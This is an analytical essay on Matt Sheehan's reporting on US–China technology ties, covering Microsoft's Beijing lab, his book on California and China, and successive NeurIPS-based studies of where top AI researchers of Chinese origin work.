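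Rosenzweig's objection is harder to answer because it also applies to lawful, openly published work. Sheehan's own view of 1998 largely supports it, because if China's AI industry would have grown more slowly without the lab, Microsoft did help to build a competitor. The lab's alumni now include senior leaders at DeepSeek. Sheehan adds in his essay that closing the lab later would not have undone that help and might have sent more of its people to Chinese employers.

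In 2023 Microsoft began applying for visas to move some of its top Beijing researchers to a new lab in Vancouver, according to TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023), which cited the *Financial Times*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told American lawmakers the same year that the company did no research on quantum computing and other sensitive technologies in China. Weise (2024) reported in *Microsoft debates what to do with AI lab in China* that the company's leaders were still arguing over the Beijing lab at the start of 2024. They considered closing it but settled on relocating some of the staff. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* now lists locations in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong.

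### California as an experiment

*The Transpacific Experiment* began in 2013, when a broken ankle and a visa problem forced Sheehan to leave China for the San Francisco Bay Area, where he had grown up. He found wealthy Chinese families buying houses in his home town, Palo Alto, and realised that many of the stories he had followed in China were also happening in California. In an interview for Asia Society's *China and California* (2019), he described the ties between the two places as the largest experiment ever in "grassroots superpower diplomacy". His book covers students, technology, Hollywood, green investment, real estate and local politics.

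He found that each followed a similar course. After the 2008 financial crisis, Californian institutions badly needed money and China had it. Both sides began with high hopes, then local people started to object, and eventually Washington stepped in. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat*, Sheehan summarized his thesis as "the closer these places come together, the more intense the frictions can be".

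In the technology chapter, Sheehan describes what he called Silicon Valley's China Paradox. In the 2010s, engineers, investors and ideas moved between the two countries more freely than ever, while the internet split in two. China had banned or beaten nearly all the American internet giants, and the big Chinese companies had failed in the United States. One of Sheehan's examples is Li Zhifei, who studied in America and worked at Google before starting an AI company in Beijing. Li had gained his experience through the open exchange of people, but he was competing with Google from behind the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

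Sheehan thought that governments were separating the two countries' technology industries by cutting off investment, restricting student visas and shutting down research collaborations. Many people had expected the paradox to end instead with companies from both countries operating freely in each other's markets. Sheehan was right that ties were weakening, but Chinese companies did better abroad than his account suggested. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the fashion retailer Shein have since built large businesses in the West, and both rely on Microsoft's cloud services to comply with foreign data rules. Reuters reports that helping Chinese firms go global had become Microsoft's biggest China-related business by the mid-2020s.

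In an excerpt adapted for the newsletter *Sinocism*, Sheehan also wrote about AI safety. He warned that rivalry could push the two countries to build machines they might not know how to control, and noted that some leading researchers saw a threat to humanity's existence. He asked whether the United States should keep its breakthroughs from China or whether a dialogue on safety would make both countries safer. The excerpt does not answer the question, but he told Kuo that the two countries had no choice but to engage on dangers such as those from emerging technologies.

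The student chapter has the clearest example of a benefit and a grievance with the same cause. The high fees Chinese students paid helped support the University of California through some of its worst financial years, but also led some Californian students to suspect that the university was selling places. Sheehan described both sides and pointed out that foreign tuition subsidised local students after the state had cut funding.

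The chapter's main character is Tim Lin, who graduated from a Californian university and founded *College Daily*, a popular WeChat account for Chinese students abroad. Americans had hoped that such students would pick up American values and either take them home or stay. Lin instead built a Chinese-language outlet for people living in America, which suggests that students could easily keep to Chinese media while abroad. *People's Republic of California*, a review in China Books Review, calls the portrait too kind and cites concerns in the *New Yorker* about the site's journalism.

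The other chapters follow the same approach. Sheehan visited the film sets of Hengdian, in Zhejiang province, for his account of Hollywood's dealings with China. He rode a tour bus with wealthy Chinese families shopping for Bay Area homes, and profiled Alex Chen, an immigrant who campaigned for Donald Trump in 2016. For the chapter on green investment, he followed Rex Parris, the Republican mayor of a struggling city in Los Angeles County, who courted the Chinese company BYD to build an electric bus factory there. Parris's opponents suggested he was letting in the Red Army.

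### The reviewers' complaint

Reviewers liked the reporting. The publisher's page for Sheehan quotes the *Wall Street Journal* calling *The Transpacific Experiment* "entertaining" and the *San Francisco Chronicle* calling it "intelligent", though publishers choose favorable quotes. Two reviewers who were more critical both thought the story of Parris and BYD was the best part.

Reviewers were less happy with the lack of conclusions. A reviewer in The World of Chinese's *Booklist* complained that Sheehan "largely refuses to answer" the large questions he raises, such as whether Silicon Valley can work with China without giving up its values. The reviewer wanted prescriptions, or at least general principles for encouraging the good kind of engagement. The reviewer in *China Books Review* also regretted the absence of "principled solutions", and thought Sheehan should have concluded that the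 gains from technology ties between the two countries were becoming unsustainable as China grew more powerful and authoritarian.

Sheehan had declined to offer a "precise cost-benefit calculation" because he thought it was too early. That is reasonable for a book of reporting. Nobody had a good way to weigh the university's tuition income against the resentment it caused, and the federal government was changing the rules while he wrote.

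The request for general principles is fair, because Sheehan plainly had some. He told Kuo that California had underinvested in public universities, affordable housing and blue-collar industries, which made Chinese money hard to refuse. He also said that too few people had thought about how the deals would benefit ordinary residents. He wanted Americans to be vigilant towards the Chinese government while still working with Chinese people and institutions. These views would not have settled the largest questions, but they would have given readers a way to judge deals like the BYD factory.

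### Joint research today

The collaborations that Sheehan feared would end have shrunk in science generally, but AI held up better, at least at first. Japanese government analysts found that joint American and Chinese research fell by 5% in 2021, while international collaboration overall rose by 7%. ETO, a project that publishes data on emerging technology, reported that AI was an exception. MERICS, a German research institute on China, cites 64,325 AI publications with both American and Chinese authors between 2010 and 2021, nearly three times as many as the next most productive pair, the United States and Britain.

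*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, found that these joint papers also tend to be influential. This gives some support to Sheehan's view that both countries gain from contact, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, since strong researchers may simply be more likely to find partners abroad.

Joint work makes up a small share of papers at the top conferences. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that about 3% of the more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers in an analysis *WIRED* published in January 2026 involved both American and Chinese institutions. A single year of data can't show whether the share is falling. The analysis also misses many of the ties that interested Sheehan, because it counts institutions rather than people. A paper by a Chinese graduate student and an American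 professor, both at Stanford, would not count as joint work, and neither would ResNet, whose authors all worked at one lab.

Researchers in the two countries also use each other's models without working together. *WIRED* found that more than 100 of the papers from Chinese institutions relied on Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta lets anyone download. More than 60 papers by American authors used Qwen, Alibaba's equivalent.

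## Have the talent findings held up?

Chinese researchers who settle in the United States still mostly stay there, which was one of the tracker's main findings. Another was that American institutions employed well over half of top-tier researchers in 2019, but by 2025 more of them worked in China than in the United States.

### The 2022 conference

In 2023, after Sheehan had left, MacroPolo repeated the count with authors from the December 2022 NeurIPS conference. The share of authors of Chinese origin had risen from 29% to 47% in three years. American institutions' share of all authors had fallen from 59% to 42%, while Chinese institutions' share had risen from 11% to 28%. Researchers had also become less mobile, with 42% working outside the country of their first degree, 13 percentage points fewer than in 2019.

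The 42% to 28% split matches Sheehan's most extreme scenario from 2020, a forced exodus to China. The split arose within three years without any expulsion, mainly because many more people who had studied and stayed in China got papers into NeurIPS.

Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions account for hardly any of the American decline. They made up 38% of the American pool in 2022, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That is about 16% of the world's top tier (0.38 × 42), the same as in 2019. Most of the 17 points the United States lost came from researchers of neither American nor Chinese origin. MacroPolo reported that people of American and Chinese origin together rose from 58% to 75% of the American pool, so everyone else fell from 42% to 25% of it, or from about 25% to about 11% of the world's top tier. India is part of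 the explanation. Nearly all its top-tier researchers worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth worked at home, and India's share of the top tier had also shrunk.

Among the most elite authors, roughly the top 2%, MacroPolo still found the United States far ahead as a place to work.

### Following 100 researchers

To find out whether Chinese researchers were leaving America, Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 675 people in the 2019 sample. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had been at American institutions, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere.

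With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share who stayed is about 79% to 92%. Even at 79%, only about 4% of the group would have left each year. The study tracked people's employers, not where they lived, so someone at Microsoft's Beijing lab would presumably count as having stayed.

In these years, Sheehan and Zhuang write, Chinese scientists in America faced long visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt the American government had racially profiled them. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that the retention rate was "honestly quite surprising". Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and the other six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

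Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua and then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers. He returned in 2023 and started Moonshot AI, which has raised more than $1 billion and makes the Kimi models. Many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models that anyone can download. A retention rate of 87% gives Yang the same weight as any other researcher. It could therefore understate the loss if the most capable people are the most likely to leave, but ten people are too few to tell whether they are.

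Six years is also a fairly short period. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) used later publications to trace people who earned science and engineering doctorates in America between 1980 and 2019. Its finding that a quarter eventually leave suggests that some of the 87 will leave later, though it covers all nationalities and many fields besides AI.

Speaking to Nikkei Asia, Sheehan answered the security argument that his 2020 essays had left out. He said nobody can know what percentage of Chinese researchers engage in economic espionage. But since Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, he found it very hard to imagine that thefts could match their contribution. This is a reasonable argument against a general ban but a weaker one against screening for particular jobs, because a single theft could do great damage and screening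 would preserve most of the contribution.

### The 2025 conference

Two groups have since analysed authors from NeurIPS 2025. Damien Ma, MacroPolo's founder, and Binyi Yang revived the tracker for Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). They call their edition v3.0. A separate "Version 3.0", on a website styled as MacroPolo's archive, is of uncertain origin and should not be relied on.

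The table compares their results with the earlier ones. The 2019 and 2022 figures are MacroPolo's, except in the bottom row. In that row, Sheehan and Zhuang reported the 37% share at Chinese institutions from the 2019 data, and the 57% comes from Ma and Yang.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier of Chinese origin | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Top tier working in the US | 59% | 42% | 34% |
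| Top tier working in China | 11% | 28% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Ma and Yang put the 2022 shares at 46% for the United States and 27% for China. The American share has since fallen 12 points from their figure, or eight from MacroPolo's, and China's share is now larger.

The two editions also used different sampling methods. MacroPolo used a small random sample, while Ma and Yang used AI tools to process more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), these were authors with full career histories on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details. The sample is large enough that the random error is under one percentage point. The larger risk is that the 60% who are missing differ from the rest.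 For example, if Chinese students fill in their profiles more carefully than other authors, the study would overstate China's share.

*The Economist*'s analysis of the same conference gives some idea of how much this might matter. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that the analysis found half of the researchers had begun their careers in China and 37% were based there, compared with Ma and Yang's 57% and 41%. Both analyses found that almost 70% of Chinese-origin researchers worked in China. If about 45% of the authors Ma and Yang left out were of Chinese origin, the share for the whole conference would be about 50%, in line with *The Economist*. The Chinese-origin share is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, but the rise since 2019 is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

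Very few foreigners have moved to China. Ma and Yang counted 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. Part of the imbalance reflects the larger number of Chinese-origin researchers. Only 13% of the top tier took a first degree in the United States, so even if people from the two countries were equally likely to move, the ratio would be more than four to one. Allowing for that, a Chinese-origin researcher is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-origin researcher is to work in China. In the past two years China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But if 69% of Chinese-origin researchers work in China, they account for about 39 percentage points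 of China's 41% share of the top tier, so nearly all of the top-tier researchers in China took their first degree there.

### Keeping researchers and attracting new ones

Sheehan and Zhuang's study measures how well the United States keeps researchers, because everyone in it was already at an American institution in 2019. It excludes, for example, a student who graduated from Tsinghua in 2023 and never applied abroad, though that student could easily be an author at NeurIPS 2025. The United States could therefore keep 87% of an older group while a growing majority of Chinese-origin authors worked in China.

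The number of people returning to China can also rise while most of those abroad stay there. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes both trends. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates, the share is about 83%. The number of scientists of Chinese ethnicity moving to China from abroad each year grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. A larger population abroad produces more returnees even if each person is no more likely to leave. If 2% go home each year, a community of 5,000 sends back 100 people and one of 50,000 sends back 1,000. The figures on returnees come from elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so they may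 not apply to AI.

Sheehan and Zhuang thought it likely that the United States was becoming less able to attract new Chinese researchers, though they acknowledged their data on this was limited. Other evidence suggests the same. Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026). About three-fifths of the Chinese-origin researchers in *The Economist*'s analysis had continued their studies in China. Ma and Yang suggest tighter American visa rules and more jobs in China's AI industry as causes. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering an offer from ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too."

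But the conference figures alone can't show that people who would once have gone to America now stay home. NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, and many of the additional Chinese authors may be people who would never have gone abroad but who now get papers accepted. Ma and Yang found that the Chinese-origin share of the American pool rose by another four points between 2022 and 2025. If it rose from the 38% that Nikkei Asia cites, Chinese-origin researchers in America made up about 14% of the world's top tier in 2025, only slightly less than the 16% of 2019. Because the conference grew so much, their number must have increased several times over. A better test would follow whole graduating classes from universities such as Tsinghua and record how many students left each year.

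Which of these is happening matters for American policy, because easier visas could win back students who wanted to come and could not, but would do little about a Chinese university system that now trains many more capable researchers. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) that a shrinking supply of students may eventually do more harm than the departures, because American science has long relied on new people coming for doctorates and staying. She also noted that pay in Silicon Valley is often two or three times what big Chinese technology companies offer, so America still strongly attracts those who can get in.

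### Who built DeepSeek

Studying a company that trains leading models gives a different view of Chinese talent from studying a conference. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), looked for career records for all 356 people named on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found them for 271. Of those, 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. The share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, depending on the 85 whose histories are unknown.

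Johnston and Zegart conclude that China can now produce frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. Their data supports this well, whatever the exact percentage, since even the lowest figure means 145 people, including ten of the 31 who worked on all seven papers.

The DeepSeek study's evidence on returning is much weaker. It reports that 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and that most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States went back. But everyone in the study had worked on papers from a Chinese company, so a high rate of return is almost guaranteed. Someone who left Tsinghua for California and stayed at Google would not be in the data. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up is the better guide to how many people go back. The DeepSeek study is more useful on what returnees contribute, since the 80 authors with any American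 affiliation had the most citations, averaging 4,108 each.

### A much larger conference

NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. For 2025, Nikkei Asia gives 5,290 and Ma and Yang give 5,823, which probably includes papers outside the main track. By Nikkei Asia's figures, the acceptance rate changed little, from 22% in 2019 to about 25% of 21,575 submissions in 2025, but the number of submissions more than tripled. Unless the number of outstanding researchers also tripled, an accepted paper is now a weaker sign that its author is one of them.

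Some of the growth comes from people who used to publish elsewhere. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracked 4,181 language-processing researchers and found that since 2020 they had shifted much of their work from their own field's conferences to general machine-learning ones. If a larger proportion moved to NeurIPS in some countries than in others, the national shares would change even if nobody had changed jobs. Chinese authors are also younger. City AM reports that nearly half of the researchers in China are still students, compared with around 30% in the West, and many have yet to decide where to work.

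The conference also misses more of the people at large companies. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026), Miserocchi, Noray and Wu matched about 150,000 computer scientists to their job histories. The share of new PhDs working for six big American technology companies three years after graduating rose from 5% to 11% between 2005 and 2020. Getting a paper into ICLR, another leading conference, made a researcher more likely to join one of these companies. Five years after joining, researchers' AI publications had fallen by about 46% compared with those of people who took tenure-track university jobs.

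This probably makes the tracker understate the American share, but it is hard to know by how much. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year go unwritten or unpublished because of these moves. If Ma and Yang's shares of authors are treated as shares of papers, the United States had about 1,980 papers at NeurIPS 2025 and China about 2,390. The United States would have matched China if roughly 400 of the missing papers had appeared there. That is almost 40% of the missing papers, which seems too many for one conference among the two dozen in the study. But the study's data mostly predates large language models, and the leading laboratories may have become more secretive since. The study also leaves out Chinese companies, where papers could be going unwritten or unpublished for the same reason.

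Rankings of institutions are less reliable than the national shares. Ma and Yang rank Peking University first, Tsinghua University second and South Korea's KAIST third. Nikkei Asia, using figures from AI World, a project affiliated with a European think tank, ranks Tsinghua first and Google second. AI World notes that many leading authors now hold university and company posts at the same time, so a ranking depends partly on which post is counted.

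### Elite researchers or wide adoption

A more basic objection to this kind of work draws on an argument by Jeffrey Ding, who counted the elite authors at the 2017 conference. He argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, shift economic power mainly by spreading across ordinary industries, which takes decades and depends more on large numbers of competent engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. In the late nineteenth century, for example, he says the United States gained on its rivals by training many mechanical engineers and using machinery widely, although Germany had the better chemists. On this view, a count of NeurIPS authors leaves out most of the people who matter.

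The freely available Chinese models give some support to Ding's argument. If a start-up in California can build on Kimi, a country can get much of the benefit of elite research done elsewhere. The ResNet paper spread in the same way.

A defender of the tracker can reply that someone has to build the models first, and that very few people do. Only 31 people worked on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers. A country that relies on others for its models can also lose access to them, and a lead of a few months may matter a lot in cyber or military work even if it has little effect on economic growth. The tracker's population has also become broader. With more than 25,000 authors, the conference is a worse guide to the elite than it was in 2019, but a better guide to how many skilled people a country can train, which is closer to what Ding wants to know.

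Author counts do not directly measure national success. China had more top-tier researchers than the United States in 2025, but in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that American laboratories still led by six to nine months in November 2026. He puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's and thinks that this capacity, along with higher pay, helps attract Chinese researchers. If he is right, the American advantage in chips also supports the country's position in talent, and a tracker that measures only talent would not show that connection.
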